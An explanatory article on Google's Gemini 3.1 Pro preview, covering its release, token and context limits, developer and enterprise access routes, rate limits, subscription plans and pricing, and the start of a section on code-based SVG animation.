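# Gemini 3.1 Pro: rollout, preview access and pricing

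## What did Google release on 19 February 2026, and what is a preview?

Gemini 3.1 Pro is a large language model that Google released on 19 February 2026 as part of its Gemini family of models. A large language model is a program that learns patterns from large amounts of text and other material and then writes a reply to what a user sends it. *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), the model card that Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, published with the release, describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks.

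Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview, so people could use it but Google could still change or withdraw it at short notice. It was available from the first day through Google's developer tools, its cloud platform, the Gemini app and the research tool NotebookLM. Google attaches different promises to two of these routes, the Gemini API and Vertex AI. The Gemini API lets developers' programs send requests to Gemini models. Vertex AI, which Google renamed the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform during 2026, is Google Cloud's platform for companies that build on AI models.

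The model accepts text, code, images, audio, video and PDF files, and returns only text. When it makes an animation or a web page, it writes code that another program has to run. Google Cloud's documentation page, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, lists limits of 1,048,576 input tokens and 65,536 output tokens for a single request. Tokens are the small units of text or other data in which Google counts and bills usage. The model's knowledge stops at January 2025, more than a year before the release, so a user who asks about anything later has to supply the facts or let the model search for them.

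### From Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro

Google launched Gemini 3 Pro, the first model in the Gemini 3 series, on 18 November 2025, according to its release notes for the Gemini API. It was also a preview. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists text, images, audio and video as inputs, with limits of about one million tokens in and 64,000 out, the same as 3.1 Pro's. Any improvement in 3.1 Pro was therefore almost entirely in the quality of its answers rather than in what a user could send.

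A week before 3.1 Pro came out, Google updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, an optional mode that improves results on hard problems by doing extra work at the time of the request, without needing a separate model. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced that the updated mode was available to Google AI Ultra subscribers and, by application, to some researchers, engineers and enterprises. The launch announcement for the new model, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*, described it as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind the Deep Think results. Its release let people without access to Deep Think use the underlying model.

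Google published little about how it made the upgrade. Google DeepMind states in the model card that 3.1 Pro is based on Gemini 3 Pro, and refers readers to the older card for the architecture, training data and hardware. Google Cloud lists improvements in software engineering, finance and spreadsheet tasks, and more efficient reasoning on its documentation page. Li notes in *Google announces Gemini 3.1 Pro for ‘complex problem-solving’*, on the technology site 9to5Google, that this was Google's first ".1" update to Gemini; the mid-year updates in the two previous generations were numbered ".5".

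Google's headline claim was that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on ARC-AGI-2, which tests whether a model can solve logic patterns it has not seen before. Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified the new score. Google's announcement described this as "more than double the reasoning performance of 3 Pro", which is generous, because no other test in the model card shows a doubling. Some scores were already too high to double. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91.9% and 3.1 Pro scored 94.3%. On MMMU-Pro, which tests understanding of images together with text, the score fell from 81.0% to 80.5%.

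### Tokens, the context window and thinking tokens

A token can be a single character or a whole word, and a long word is usually split into several tokens. Google's *Understand and count tokens* equates one token with about four characters, and 100 tokens with about 60 to 80 English words. The sentence "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog." has 44 characters, or about 11 tokens.

Audio and images also use tokens. Google converts audio at a fixed 32 tokens per second, so an 8.4-hour recording, the longest that Gemini 3.1 Pro accepts, comes to roughly 968,000 tokens and nearly reaches the input limit by itself. Google Cloud's documentation lists 1,120 tokens per image at the default resolution and a maximum of 3,000 images per prompt, but about 936 images at that resolution would reach the input limit. Sending more requires a lower resolution.

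The context window is the most tokens a model can take into account in one request. Google Cloud's *Long context* compares it to a person's short-term memory and equates a million tokens to about eight English novels of average length, or 50,000 lines of code. Google Cloud puts retrieval accuracy at about 99% when the user wants one fact from a long input, but warns that accuracy drops when the user wants several. According to the model card, on MRCR v2, a long-context test that Google ran with eight target items in the input, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 84.9% at the 128,000-token setting and scored 26.3% at one million tokens, the same as Gemini 3 Pro at that length.

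Thinking tokens are those a model writes while reasoning, before it answers. A developer can get a summary of the reasoning but not the full text. Google charges for every thinking token as output, as its *Gemini thinking* explains. Developers can set the depth of reasoning to low, medium or high (the default for Gemini 3.1 Pro), but they cannot turn thinking off. The wait can be long. On launch day the programmer Simon Willison asked for a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, and the model thought for 323.9 seconds before producing it, as he reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026).

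Suppose a user pastes in a 3,000-word report and asks for a 150-word summary. At 75 words per 100 tokens, the report is about 4,000 tokens, less than half a percent of the context window, and the summary is about 200. Suppose the model also generates 1,000 thinking tokens (an invented figure, since the model adjusts its effort to the difficulty of the request). Google then bills for about 4,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens, which is six times the number of tokens in the summary.

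### Preview and general availability

A preview comes before general availability, the stage at which Google offers a model as stable and fit for production. Production means use in a product or business process that real customers depend on. Google defines the two terms separately for the Gemini API and Google Cloud, and makes slightly different promises under each. Both sets of definitions applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

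Google usually calls a generally available model on the Gemini API "stable". In its list of models as of 27 July 2026, Google says that a stable model usually does not change and that most production apps should use one. A preview model also "may be used for production". Google typically charges for it, may apply tighter rate limits (caps on requests or tokens over a given period), and promises at least two weeks' notice before deprecating it (scheduling its removal). Google also releases experimental models to gather feedback, and considers them generally unsuitable for production.

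These rules predate the summer. In *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, a thread on Google's developer forum from the weeks after the launch, one developer cited the two-week rule and understood it as the minimum time between the announcement of a deprecation and the shutdown. That interval matters to anyone with a working product, because two weeks is not much time to move a program to another model, retest its answers and fix whatever has broken.

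A developer could also end up on a preview without choosing one. Google maintains aliases, such as gemini-pro-latest, which it can point at different models over time, and the newest model behind an alias may be a stable, preview or experimental release. On 21 January 2026, Google switched gemini-pro-latest to the preview of Gemini 3 Pro. It promises two weeks' notice by email before such a change. To avoid being switched to another model this way, a developer has to put the exact model ID in the program, in this case gemini-3.1-pro-preview, which works only as long as the preview lasts.

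Google Cloud's general definitions for its products are stricter. A preview product is ready for customers to test but may be incomplete. Google does not commit to providing technical support for it and offers no service-level agreement, a contractual promise about how reliably a service will run. Unless Google says otherwise, customers should use a preview only in test environments. A generally available product is open to all customers and ready for production, with a service-level agreement where one applies.

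Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* (2026), in the version of 22 April, forbid customers to use generative AI previews for commercial or production purposes or to show the output to third parties. However, the terms lift both restrictions for certain models used through the Vertex AI API, including Gemini 3.1 Pro. A company could therefore sell a product built on the model under those terms. The exemption did not include a support commitment or a service-level agreement, so the company bore the risk of an outage.

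On Vertex AI, preview and stable models differ most in the notice customers get before a shutdown. Google Cloud's Deprecation Policy, the part of its contracts that governs how it retires services, excludes everything that has not reached general availability. According to a 1 May 2026 copy of its model lifecycle page, Google Cloud announces a stable model's retirement date once the next stable version is public, blocks new access one month before that date, and usually answers requests with an error after it. The page gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, which became stable on 17 June 2025, a retirement date of "not before October 16, 2026", so a company that adopted it on the first day could count on at least sixteen months of use. It did not list Gemini 3.1 Pro among the stable models, so it gave no such date for it.

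### Why Google began with a preview

In the launch announcement, Google said it was releasing the model in preview to validate the updates it had made since Gemini 3 Pro and to make further progress in areas such as "ambitious agentic workflows" before the general release. In an agentic workflow, the model plans and carries out a series of steps, often using other software. For example, it might find a fault in a program, correct it and run the tests. An error in an early step can spoil all the later ones, so this kind of work is difficult to judge from single questions and answers. Wide use by developers is a plausible way to find such errors, although Google did not say what result would count as validation.

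Google said it would make the model generally available "soon" but gave no date, as Android Authority's *Gemini 3.1 Pro is here with better reasoning and problem-solving* (2026) noted on launch day. Google's earlier previews gave conflicting indications of how long that might take. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from a public preview on 4 April 2025 to a stable release on 17 June, in under eleven weeks, with two more preview versions in between. Gemini 3 Pro had been in preview for three months when 3.1 Pro arrived and still had no stable release. Google Cloud says previews of its products last about six months on average, which would have suggested general availability in August 2026. On 27 July, more than five months after the launch, Google still listed Gemini 3.1 Pro as a preview.

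## How could developers and companies use the model?

Google opened Gemini 3.1 Pro to developers and companies through six products: the Gemini API with Google AI Studio, Gemini CLI, Google Antigravity, Android Studio, Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise. All six offered the same preview, but under different conditions. Some users paid per token, while others used an allowance included in a subscription.

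### The Gemini API and Google AI Studio

Google AI Studio is a website where developers can try a model and get an API key, a secret code that identifies their program to Google. The program sends its requests to the Gemini API with the key and a model ID. This is the usual route for building an app or service. Google gives new users a key by default, but 3.1 Pro had no free API tier, so developers also had to link a billing account. In October 2026, Google's *Billing* page listed a minimum first payment of $5 for prepaid accounts.

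The preview supported most of the features a developer would expect, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview*, Google's API reference page for the model. Through function calling, the model could call functions in the developer's program, such as one that looks up an order, and use the results in its answer. It could also run code it had written (code execution), draw on Google Search results (search grounding), read web pages that the developer named, search uploaded files, and reply in a fixed format that another program could process. Developers could use context caching, which stores a long prompt so that reusing it costs less, and could run requests through the Batch, Flex or Priority options. Google also added the medium thinking level with this model.

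Google added some features after the launch. On 18 March, it introduced grounding with Google Maps for Gemini 3 models and let developers use its built-in tools and their own functions in a single request. A travel app could then find a hotel on Google Maps and check its own booking system in the same request. Google added Flex and Priority on 1 April.

The model returned only text, so developers who wanted to generate images or audio had to use another model. It also did not support the Live API, which Google offers for real-time voice conversation. Google released a preview of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live for that purpose on 26 March.

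### The customtools model ID

Google published the model under two IDs. Most programs used gemini-3.1-pro-preview. Google intended the other, gemini-3.1-pro-preview-customtools, for agents that have both the developer's own tools and bash, a program that runs typed commands.

The problem with giving a model both bash and specialised tools is that they overlap. If a coding agent has a tool called view_file, for example, the model can read a file by calling that tool or by typing a bash command that prints the file's contents. Bash can also search, edit and delete files, so it can replace most of the specialised tools, and a model may end up using it for everything. When Google released a version of its coding agent, the Antigravity Agent, in May 2026, it had no tool for searching files and used shell commands instead. Google added two dedicated search tools in September.

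Overuse of the command line matters because bash commands can bypass the safeguards that developers often build into their own tools. A custom tool might check whether the agent has permission to open a file, record what it read, or show the user a change before making it.

Google says the customtools ID is better at prioritising a developer's own tools, such as view_file and search_code. It costs the same as the main ID, but Google warns that quality may fluctuate on tasks that do not benefit from such tools, so it is a poor default for ordinary questions. Neither of Google's reference pages for the model gives figures for how often each version chooses the right tool, so developers who wanted to know had to run the same tasks on both.

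The customtools ID was available on the Gemini API from 19 February, but Google dates its release on Vertex AI to 23 February. By late November, Google applied older upload limits to it on Vertex AI, with a maximum of 1,000 pages per PDF, compared with 3,000 for the main ID.

### Rate limits, usage tiers and spend caps

Google limits use of the Gemini API even for paying developers. It usually measures usage by requests per minute, input tokens per minute and requests per day. A program that exceeds any one of these limits gets an error, even if it is well below the other two. The limits apply to a whole project, so creating more API keys within it does not raise them.

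Google shows the exact rate limits only in AI Studio, where they depend on the account, and does not guarantee them. A company therefore could not tell from the public documentation how many requests per minute it would get from 3.1 Pro.

Google published the rules for sorting accounts into usage tiers and the spending limit for each tier. The figures below are from September 2026. The last column covers Batch, which lets developers queue requests for slower, cheaper processing.

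| Usage tier | How an account qualified | Monthly spend cap | Spend limit per 10 minutes | Gemini 3.1 Pro tokens in the batch queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 | Linked a billing account | $250 | $10 | 5 million |
| Tier 2 | Had paid $100, with 3 days since the first payment | $2,000 | $50 | 500 million |
| Tier 3 | Had paid $1,000, with 30 days since the first payment | $20,000 to $100,000 or more | $200 | 1 billion |

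The step from Tier 1 to Tier 2 matters most for large jobs. A Tier 1 account could queue only four prompts that filled the model's context window, while a Tier 2 account could queue more than 400. Spending on any Google Cloud service counted towards the higher tiers, so an established cloud customer could reach them sooner. The ten-minute spending limits did not apply to every account, and they changed during the year. In July, Google allowed Tier 2 accounts $200 per ten minutes, four times September's figure.

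On 12 March 2026, Google introduced an optional monthly spending cap that developers could set for each project. Four days later, in *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs*, Stephen and Babar (2026) announced new usage tiers, each with a maximum monthly spend across the whole billing account. They said the tiers were meant to manage load and give developers fair access, and that Google was also lowering the spending needed to reach the higher tiers. Google planned to enforce the account caps from 1 April, according to Change Radar's *Google API Changes & Updates*, which tracks changes to Google's developer products.

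When an account reaches its cap, Google pauses the Gemini API for every project on that account until the first day of the next month. A Tier 1 account spending the full $10 every ten minutes would reach its cap in a little over four hours. The pause helps protect against a faulty program or a stolen key, but it could also keep a small company's suddenly popular app offline for weeks unless Google agrees to raise the cap or the account moves up a tier. On Google's developer forum, Donald, in *Why "[Billing Update] Gemini API usage tier updates and billing caps starting Apr 2026"*, asked why Google could not "just charge us and let us pay".

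The spending caps that developers set for themselves are less exact. Google's billing data can be about ten minutes late, and the developer pays for anything spent in the meantime. Batch jobs and long agent sessions can also exceed a project's cap.

On 23 March, Google began moving developers to Prepay, which requires them to buy credit before using it. The credit expires after 12 months, and Google refunds it only if the account switches to paying after use. When the balance reaches zero, every key on the account stops working at once. Developers can avoid this by setting up automatic top-ups, with an optional monthly limit.

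### Gemini CLI

Gemini CLI is a coding assistant that runs in a terminal, a text window for typing commands. Google listed it among the ways to access 3.1 Pro at launch, but Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* record support for the model only from version 0.31.0, dated 27 February, eight days after launch.

To get the model, a user updated the program, signed in and typed /model to choose a setting. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on Gemini CLI* explains that under the default Auto setting, the program sent complex prompts to the Pro model and simple ones to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash. Users who wanted the most capable model for every prompt had to select Pro.

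The daily allowance depended on how the user signed in. In May 2026, Google's *Quotas and pricing* gave these limits:

- 1,000 requests for a free Google account
- 1,500 for subscribers to Google AI Pro, Google's mid-priced consumer plan, and 2,000 for those on its top plan, Google AI Ultra
- 1,500 for the Standard edition of Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding product for organisations, and 2,000 for the Enterprise edition
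- 250 for an unpaid API key, which worked only with Flash models

Users with a paid API key or a Vertex AI account paid for their tokens instead. The cheaper Google AI Plus subscription did not include access to the model in Gemini CLI. One user who had just bought a year of it reported this on Google's forum in a post titled *Bought "Google AI Plus" cannot use gemini3.1-pro on gemini cli*.

These allowances could run out sooner than their size suggests. Google's *Quotas and limits* says that one prompt may lead to several requests, and that requests to all models count towards the same daily total. If an agent needed 15 requests to fix a bug (an invented figure), an AI Pro subscriber could fix 100 bugs a day, or fewer if requests to Flash had already used part of the allowance.

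It is unclear how long free accounts could use 3.1 Pro this way. Google opened Gemini 3 Pro to free CLI users in December 2025. Change Radar later noted posts from developers who said Google would restrict Pro models to paying subscribers from 25 March 2026, but it found no Google announcement confirming this.

Organisations on Gemini Code Assist also needed an administrator to switch their release channel to Preview in the Google Cloud settings. Each user then had to turn on preview features in the CLI and restart it.

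Consumer subscribers could use the model through Gemini CLI for less than four months. On 18 June, Google stopped serving free, AI Pro and AI Ultra accounts there and directed their users to the Antigravity products, according to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*. Code Assist Standard and Enterprise customers kept their access.

### Google Antigravity and Android Studio

Google Antigravity is a programming environment built around agents. The user describes a task, and one or more agents plan it, write the code and test the result, in a web browser if necessary. Google offers it on a free plan and to AI Pro and Ultra subscribers.

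People needed an up-to-date copy of Antigravity to use Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3 Deprecated Before 3.1 Is Fully Rolled Out Across Devices*, tensedLad complained that Gemini 3 had disappeared from Antigravity before its replacement reached everyone. Google advised downloading the latest release, which it said offered the model in two versions, Gemini 3.1 Pro (High) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (Low).

The quotas in Antigravity caused more complaints than the installation. In December 2025, Google (2025) told AI Pro and Ultra subscribers that their quotas would refresh every five hours, while free users would get a weekly limit. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that by 12 March 2026, Google's plans page said AI Pro quotas refreshed every five hours only until subscribers reached a weekly limit. Ultra subscribers had no weekly limit at that point. A Pro subscriber who used up the week's quota in one long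 session could therefore wait days for more. One Reddit user reported having no 3.1 Pro quota left after two days without opening Antigravity.

Google answered one such complaint, in the forum thread *[URGENT] Google AI Pro in Antigravity*, by saying that the AI Pro plan included generous limits for Gemini Flash and a "baseline quota" of the most advanced models. Subscribers who wanted more could buy AI credits or move to Ultra. By that description, AI Pro was a plan for working with Flash and trying out 3.1 Pro, which fell short of the "highest, most generous rate limits" that Google had advertised to both groups of subscribers in December.

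In May, after another round of criticism, Google tripled the Gemini limits on all paid Antigravity plans and reset everyone's weekly quota, Android Authority reported. It is hard to say how much use of 3.1 Pro this allowed. According to Agentpedia's *Pricing Guide*, an independent guide to coding tools, Google advertised Ultra as giving 5 or 20 times the AI Pro quota, depending on the version of the plan, but did not publish the AI Pro quota. Google also measures usage by how much work an agent does, so a hard task uses more quota than an easy one. Subscribers had to track their usage by checking the percentage remaining in the model menu. By 30 October, when Agentpedia checked Google's documentation, Ultra had a weekly limit too, though a higher one.

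Google listed Android Studio, its program for writing Android apps, among the places where developers could use the preview from launch day. Google gave less detail about this route than about any other, and the launch announcement included no set-up steps or usage allowance for it.

### Vertex AI and Gemini Enterprise

Companies could build 3.1 Pro into their own systems through Vertex AI and manage it alongside their other Google Cloud services. Their developers needed a Google Cloud project and credentials, and used the same model IDs as on the Gemini API.

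By default, companies on Vertex AI drew on a shared pool of capacity, which Google divides among its customers according to demand. They could instead buy Provisioned Throughput, which reserves a set amount of capacity in advance. Google did not offer Provisioned Throughput for the customtools ID, so companies using that ID for their coding agents had to rely on the shared pool, even during busy periods.

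Google served 3.1 Pro on Vertex AI only through its global endpoint, which was a more serious restriction for some companies. An endpoint is the address a program sends requests to. A regional endpoint keeps processing in a particular place, such as a group of data centres in Germany. With a global endpoint, Google decides where to process each request, and the customer cannot restrict it to one country.

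The global endpoint was the only one listed for 3.1 Pro in June 2026, and that had not changed by late November. A hospital whose rules require patient records to stay in Germany could store them in a German data centre, but to summarise one with 3.1 Pro it would have to send the text to the global endpoint, and Google might process it outside Germany. The hospital would have to remove the protected information first or choose a model with a suitable regional endpoint. Google's *Plans*, an overview of the ways to pay for Gemini CLI, advertises regional data residency (keeping data in a chosen region) as a benefit of Vertex AI, so a customer could easily have assumed that it covered 3.1 Pro.

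Gemini Enterprise is a separate product from the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which is Google's new name for Vertex AI. PYMNTS's *Google Expands Gemini 3.1 Pro Across Cloud and Enterprise Platforms* describes Gemini Enterprise as an AI product for corporate data and workflows. Its users are mostly employees who want to ask questions about company documents or set up simple agents without writing code. The edition an organisation buys determines how much each person can do. In the education versions, for example, Google Cloud allows 40 assistant queries a day on the basic edition and 200 on the Pro edition. These limits apply to the assistant as a whole, and there is no separate allowance for 3.1 Pro.

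*Introducing Gemini 3.1 Pro on Google Cloud* (Gerstenhaber, 2026) announced the preview on both products and quoted several companies that had tried it early. JetBrains, which makes programming software, reported an improvement of up to 15% over its best results with Gemini 3 Pro, with fewer output tokens. The figure is a reason to test the model, but other companies may not see the same gain, because Google chose which customers to quote and "up to" describes the best case.

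### Access through other firms

Many developers could use 3.1 Pro through GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that works inside other programs, without dealing with Google. Copilot began offering the model on launch day. GitHub (2026) gradually made it available on the Pro, Pro+, Business and Enterprise plans, in the editors Visual Studio Code and Visual Studio, on its website and in its mobile apps. Individual subscribers chose the model from a menu, but on the Business and Enterprise plans an administrator had to enable it first.

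In March, GitHub extended access to three more programming environments, according to its post *Gemini 3.1 Pro is now available in JetBrains IDEs, Xcode, and Eclipse* (2026). On 2 June, it made the model available in its command-line tool and in an agent that runs on GitHub's servers, according to GitHub's *Gemini models in Copilot CLI, cloud agent, and the Copilot app* (2026). By then, students could also use the model on their Copilot plan. GitHub still labelled it a preview, but did not give that label to Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was listed next to it.

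The code editor Cursor also offered the model, with tools for searching files, running terminal commands and controlling a browser. Cursor charged by usage, drawing on a pool its plans set aside for other companies' models. Databricks, which makes software for analysing company data, said in Google's launch announcement that it was bringing the model to its platform.

Vercel, a web hosting company, offers AI Gateway, which gives developers one API for models from many companies. Developers could switch to 3.1 Pro by changing the model name to google/gemini-3.1-pro-preview, according to Vercel's *Gemini 3.1 Pro is live on AI Gateway*. The gateway can retry a failed request or send it to another provider, which is useful for a preview that was sometimes slow or unavailable. Developers who already had a Google key could use it through the gateway, but Google's limits on that key would still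 apply.

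## What did subscribers and free users get?

Non-developers could use Gemini 3.1 Pro in the Gemini app, Google's chat assistant for phones and web browsers, and in NotebookLM. Everyone could use it in the app, including free users, but usage limits depended on the plan. In NotebookLM, only subscribers to the two most expensive plans got it.

### The plans and their prices

In February 2026, Google sold three AI subscriptions for personal accounts: AI Plus, AI Pro and AI Ultra. ClickUp, which makes project-management software, put their monthly US prices in the first half of the year at $7.99, $19.99 and $249.99. Zenken's *Gemini Usage Limits Explained* (2026) gives the same price for Ultra in March, discounted to $124.99 for a new subscriber's first three months. The subscriptions also included benefits unrelated to 3.1 Pro, such as the two terabytes of storage and Gemini inside Gmail and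 Google Docs that came with AI Pro.

Plus and Ultra became cheaper during the year. On 19 May, Google introduced an Ultra plan at $100 a month, according to its *Release Notes* (2026) for the app. In early December, Google's plans page listed Plus at $4.99 and two versions of Ultra at $99.99 and $199.99. AI Pro cost $19.99, the same as in September 2025.

### Choosing the model in the Gemini app

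Users accessed 3.1 Pro in the app by selecting "Pro" from a drop-down menu. This option was separate from the AI Pro plan, so free users could select it too. The other two options in the spring were Fast, for everyday tasks, and Thinking, which balanced speed and reasoning.

Before the launch, the "Pro" option selected Gemini 3 Pro. TechRadar's *Google just upgraded Gemini again* reported that the same option now selected 3.1 Pro on every plan, and that some users found the new model had less personality and empathy. By April, Google's list of menu options had no entry for the older model, so users who preferred it could not switch back.

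At launch, Google promised "higher limits" for AI Pro and Ultra subscribers without giving numbers. The limits below are from a Google help page as of 15 April 2026, and the prices are from earlier that year.

| Plan | Monthly price | Gemini 3.1 Pro prompts per day | Context window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | "Basic access", no number | 32,000 tokens |
| AI Plus | $7.99 | Up to 30 | 128,000 tokens |
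| AI Pro | $19.99 | Up to 100 | 1 million tokens |
| AI Ultra | $249.99 | Up to 500 | 1 million tokens |

Free users could not tell from this how many prompts they would get. In September 2025, they had five prompts a day with Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the flagship, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini’s daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. Google replaced this limit with "Basic access" after Gemini 3 came out, and BGR's *Google Just Nerfed Gemini's Free Tier Thanks To Gemini 3's Popularity* noted that the company had not explained the phrase. AI Pro subscribers had 100 prompts a day before and after the change.

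The context window made as much difference as the number of prompts. Only AI Pro and Ultra subscribers got the model's full million tokens, which Google equates to about 1,500 pages of text. By the same measure, a free user had room for about 48 pages and a Plus subscriber for about 190. Google warned that if a user went over the limit, the answer might not take all the material into account, so a free user who uploaded a 200-page contract could get a fluent answer based on only part of it.

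The published numbers were maximums. Google spread the allowance over the day, and long prompts, large files and long conversations could use it up sooner. Google could also change the limits without notice, and said it might cut them for free and Plus users first when demand was high. Work in Canvas, the app's space for writing and coding, counted towards the limit of the selected model. A user who ran out of Pro prompts could continue the same chat with Fast.

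For 3.1 Pro alone, Ultra was poor value at these prices. Subscribers who used every prompt in a 30-day month paid about 0.7 cents per prompt on AI Pro and about 1.7 cents on Ultra, because Ultra cost 12.5 times as much for five times as many prompts. The reason to choose Ultra was that it had features the other plans lacked, such as ten Deep Think prompts a day.

### NotebookLM

NotebookLM is a research tool that answers questions using sources the user adds to a notebook, such as PDFs, web pages or lecture notes. A student might upload a term's readings, ask where two authors disagree, and check the answer against the readings. NotebookLM can also turn the sources into an Audio Overview, a spoken discussion of the material.

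From launch day, Google offered 3.1 Pro in NotebookLM "exclusively for Pro and Ultra users", but it did not publish how many prompts they could send to the model there. Zenken's guide lists an AI Pro allowance of 500 notebooks with up to 300 sources each, which limits storage rather than the number of questions a subscriber can ask 3.1 Pro.

Google's *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in December's Gemini Drop* (2025) announced that users could add their notebooks to a Gemini chat as sources. A Plus subscriber with that feature could in principle have got around the restriction by selecting Pro in the app and asking about a notebook there, within the plan's smaller context window.

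Google renamed the product Gemini Notebook later in the year. On the December plans page, Google described each plan's allowance for it only in words, from "Limited" to "Highest", and did not name the model it used.

### Google drops the daily prompt count

On 17 May 2026, Google stopped counting prompts for adult users of the app and began measuring how much computing work each request took. The change reached users under 18 on 24 July. Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits* explains that the calculation depends on the complexity of the prompt, the features in use and the length of the chat. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the user reaches a weekly limit. Google listed the Pro model among the things that use up the allowance faster.

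Google now expressed each plan's allowance as a multiple of another plan's. Plus subscribers got twice the standard limits for free users, and AI Pro subscribers got four times those limits. Ultra subscribers got 5 or 20 times the AI Pro allowance, as in Antigravity. Google did not say how large the standard limits were, so subscribers could no longer work out how many 3.1 Pro prompts they were paying for.

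AI Pro had allowed more than three times as many 3.1 Pro prompts as Plus in April, but under the multiples it allowed only twice as much use. Ultra became better value. At December's prices, the $99.99 version cost five times as much as AI Pro for five times the use, and the $199.99 version cost ten times as much for twenty times the use.

Subscribers could track their usage as a percentage in the app's settings, according to T3's *Google's huge Gemini changes just kicked in*, which also reported complaints on Reddit about the new limits. T3 noted that many owners of Google's Pixel phones were on AI Pro because new devices came with a free trial. On 26 May, nine days after the change, Google still gave the old figure of 100 prompts a day on the British version of its limits page.

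### Free and Plus users lose the Pro option

In early October, Google announced that it would restrict the choice of models on its two cheapest plans. TechRadar's *If you're on the free or Plus tiers for Google AI*, published on 4 October, listed the models then behind the menu options: Flash-Lite 3.5 for the fastest answers, Flash 3.6 for general help and Pro 3.1 for advanced reasoning. People who chose Pro still got 3.1 Pro, more than seven months after its launch.

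Free users lost both Flash and Pro on 9 October, a change Moon (2026) had reported for the technology site Engadget three days earlier in *Google removes free access to Gemini Flash and Pro on October 9*. They kept Flash-Lite. They could also no longer switch models by hand, and their menu now offered "Auto", according to Li (2026) in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. Losing Flash was probably the bigger change for many of them, because Google had made Flash 3.6 available to every app user in July, whereas free access to Pro had always been limited and uncertain.

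Plus subscribers kept Flash and Flash-Lite but lost Pro. Mehta (2026), in *Google is downgrading Gemini for users on budget plans*, gave 9 October as the date Pro access would end for them as well, but Google's help page told them to wait for an email with their own date. The emails arrived in mid-October and gave 13 November, according to Sharma (2026) in *Google is now emailing Gemini subscribers about a change* and Romero (2026) in *Gemini AI Plus subscribers will lose access to Pro models next month*.

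The restriction also covered AI Mode, the chat version of Google Search. Subscribers on the Plus plan could continue old conversations that had used a Pro model, but only with a different model. To keep using Pro, they had to move from the $4.99 plan to the $19.99 plan.

AI Pro and Ultra subscribers kept all three options, and AI Pro gained Deep Think, which only Ultra had offered in the spring. Google also let users set a model's effort to low, medium or high. Higher effort gave more thorough answers but used more of the allowance.

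### Could subscribers still choose 3.1 Pro in December?

Free and Plus users could not use Gemini 3.1 Pro because Google had closed the Pro option to them. AI Pro and Ultra subscribers probably could not use it either. On 13 October, Google gave these subscribers a newer model, Gemini 4 Argon (Google, *Gemini 4 Argon comes to the Gemini app*, 2026). Romero described Argon as the app's new high-performance model. Ultra subscribers got Gemini 4 Carbon from 10 November, according to Keverenge's *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (2026).

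Google had limited Argon to the two higher plans, so Plus subscribers presumably still had 3.1 Pro during their last month with the Pro option. If so, they were the last app users for whom "Pro" clearly meant 3.1 Pro.

By early December, Google's plans page listed only Gemini 4 models: Hydrogen for Plus, Neon for AI Pro and Carbon for Ultra. Google did not state there that it had withdrawn 3.1 Pro, but the model's absence is strong evidence that it had. Someone who wanted 3.1 Pro had no good reason to buy a subscription for it.

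### A month of AI Pro compared with paying by the token

Whether AI Pro was cheaper than the Gemini API depended mostly on how often a person used the model and how much text they sent. Summarising a 3,000-word report, as in the earlier example, used about 4,000 input tokens and 1,200 output tokens. For this comparison, each report starts a new chat, the month has 30 days, and the user pays Google's launch rates of $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, which applied to prompts of up to 200,000 tokens.

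The input then costs 0.8 cents and the output 1.44 cents, so each summary costs 2.24 cents. At that price, $19.99 a month pays for about 892 summaries, or roughly 30 a day.

| Summaries per day | Cost per month by the token | Cost per month with AI Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $6.72 | $19.99 |
| 30 | $20.16 | $19.99 |
| 100 | $67.20 | $19.99 |

Most people do not ask an AI model to summarise 30 reports a day, so the API was cheaper for short, occasional requests. But a request that included a 75,000-word book, or about 100,000 tokens, cost about 21 cents, so AI Pro paid for itself at 94 such requests a month, or about three a day. Follow-up questions cost about the same, because the program had to send the book again with each one unless the developer used context caching. Without caching, ten questions about the same book cost a little over $2.

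The bottom row of the table is based on the 100-prompt daily limit Google listed in April. After 17 May, subscribers could not be sure of getting that many prompts, and long documents used up the allowance faster. The comparison also leaves out the storage and the finished app that came with AI Pro.

App subscribers who chose "Pro" got whichever model Google had assigned to that option, while developers could stay on 3.1 Pro by using its model ID in the API.

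## What is code-based animation, and how well did the model do it?

Code-based animation is a moving picture that a computer draws from written instructions, whereas a video plays back stored images. Gemini 3.1 Pro returns only text, but that text can be code in SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics), a format that describes shapes by their position, size and colour. A web browser reads the code and draws the picture. Google put animated SVGs first among the demonstrations in its launch announcement, and Simon Willison also tested the model with an SVG drawing on launch day.

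### How a text file becomes a moving picture

This complete SVG file shows a red ball sliding back and forth along the ground. Anyone can save it as ball.svg and open it in a browser.

```
<svg xmlns="http://www.w3.org/2000/svg" viewBox="0 0 200 100">
  <line x1="0" y1="80" x2="200" y2="80" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="20" cy="60" r="20" fill="red">
    <animate attributeName="cx" values="20;180;20" dur="4s" repeatCount="indefinite"/>
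  </circle>
</svg>
```

1. The first line opens the picture. The xmlns address identifies the code as SVG, and viewBox sets up a grid 200 units wide and 100 units high.
2. The second draws the ground, a black line from the left edge to the right edge. SVG counts downwards from the top, so a y value of 80 is near the bottom.
3. The third draws a red circle with a radius of 20 and its centre 20 units across and 60 down, so that it rests on the ground.
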